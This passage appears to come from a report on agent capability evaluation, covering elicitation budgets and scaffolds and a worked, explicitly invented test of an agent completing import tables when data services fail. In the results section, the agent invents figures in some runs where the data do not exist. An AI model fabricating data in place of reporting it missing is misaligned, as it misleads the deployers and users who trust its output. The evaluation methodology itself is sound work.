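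AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would tell evaluators how large a budget an agent needs before its failure is useful evidence about its ability. It plans to set them by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes lucky single successes. If reach is 40 percent at 1 million tokens, 55 percent at 4 million, and 56 percent at both 16 and 64 million, a budget of 16 million would be informative and one of 1 million would not.

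Such a minimum would need regular revision, because newer models often keep improving at budgets where older ones have levelled off. A curve can also stay flat at zero before it rises, as it did for completions of AISI's simulated network attack. The check therefore has to extend well past the point where the curve first looks flat, at least for tasks that nobody has solved yet.

The EU Code of Practice requires developers' elicitation to match that of potential misusers. To judge whether a developer has met this requirement, a reader needs to know which scaffolds it tried, what budget it gave the agent and whether the score was still rising. Hardy and colleagues' results also show why NIST's draft guidance puts the objective first. The objective determines whether an extra task or an extra scaffold is the better use of resources.

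### A worked report

The following report describes an invented test of one model, in which the agent has to complete 60 import tables. In 20 tasks, the data service fails briefly and then recovers. In another 20, it shuts down permanently, but a second service has the data. In the last 20, the missing data don't exist anywhere. The evaluator uses a plain scaffold and a tuned one.

| Setting | Plain scaffold | Tuned scaffold |
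|---|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version, high reasoning | Same |
| Prompt | The task only | Also general recovery rules and a list of tools by purpose |
| Preparation | None | Two days of work on 30 separate practice tasks |
| Tools and errors | Both services; errors name the cause but no remedy | Same |
| Automatic retries | None | Up to three, for data requests only |
| Token budget | 8 million of all kinds; the agent isn't told | Same |
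| Attempts | Ten per task; environment reset, same obstacle each time | Same |
| Submissions | One, with no feedback | Same |
| Scoring | Full correct table, or a correct report that the data don't exist | Same |
| Average cost per run | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The "preparation" row shows how much help the developer supplied in advance. Kang and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores for a range of setups, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. The two scaffolds are two points in that range.

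In the results, the three budget columns show pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. The next two columns show pass@5 and pass^5 at 8 million tokens. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

| Obstacle | Scaffold | 0.5 million | 2 million | 8 million | pass@5 | pass^5 | Still rising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief failure | Plain | 70 | 77 | 78 | 98 | 55 | No |
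| Brief failure | Tuned | 85 | 91 | 91 | 100 | 74 | No |
| Closed service | Plain | 20 | 27 | 28 | 53 | 10 | No |
| Closed service | Tuned | 24 | 41 | 58 | 78 | 35 | Yes |
| No data anywhere | Plain | 38 | 49 | 50 | 68 | 32 | No |
| No data anywhere | Tuned | 70 | 76 | 76 | 90 | 55 | No |

A curve counts as still rising if any run first succeeded between 4 and 8 million tokens. With the tuned scaffold and a closed service, 16 of the 200 runs did.

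The rows for the closed service show why the evaluator needed a second scaffold. The model's score levelled off at 28 percent in the plain scaffold, but the same model reached 58 percent in the tuned one and was still improving. With only the plain scaffold's results, a reader could have mistaken 28 percent for the model's limit.

Two details belong in the text under the table. For brief failures, the tuned scaffold's automatic retries cleared the fault in 120 of 200 runs before any error reached the model, so the 91 percent is weak evidence about the model's judgement. Where no data existed, the agent invented figures in 18 percent of runs with the plain scaffold and 4 percent with the tuned one. Because another attempt can't produce data that don't exist, this rate matters more to a deployer than pass@5.

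The evaluator can then add one sentence on what the results bound and one on what they leave open:

- **Bounded:** A deployer who can build a similar scaffold and spend 8 million tokens per run can get past a closed service in at least about 58 percent of single attempts on tasks like these (95 percent interval 41 to 75).
- **Not bounded:** The results set no upper limit for such a deployer, because the curve was still rising and the evaluator didn't try larger budgets, other scaffolds or human help.

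The 78 percent for pass@5 would be a lower bound only for a deployer who can reset the environment and recognise a correct table.

All 1,200 runs would cost $2,700, two thirds of it for the tuned scaffold. The margin around 58 percent is 17 points on each side, mostly because 20 tasks are a small sample and some are much easier for the agent than others. Running 40 such tasks five times each, rather than 20 tasks ten times each, would narrow the margin to about 13 points at the same cost. To rank this model against another, the evaluator should instead spend the money on running the second model in both scaffolds.
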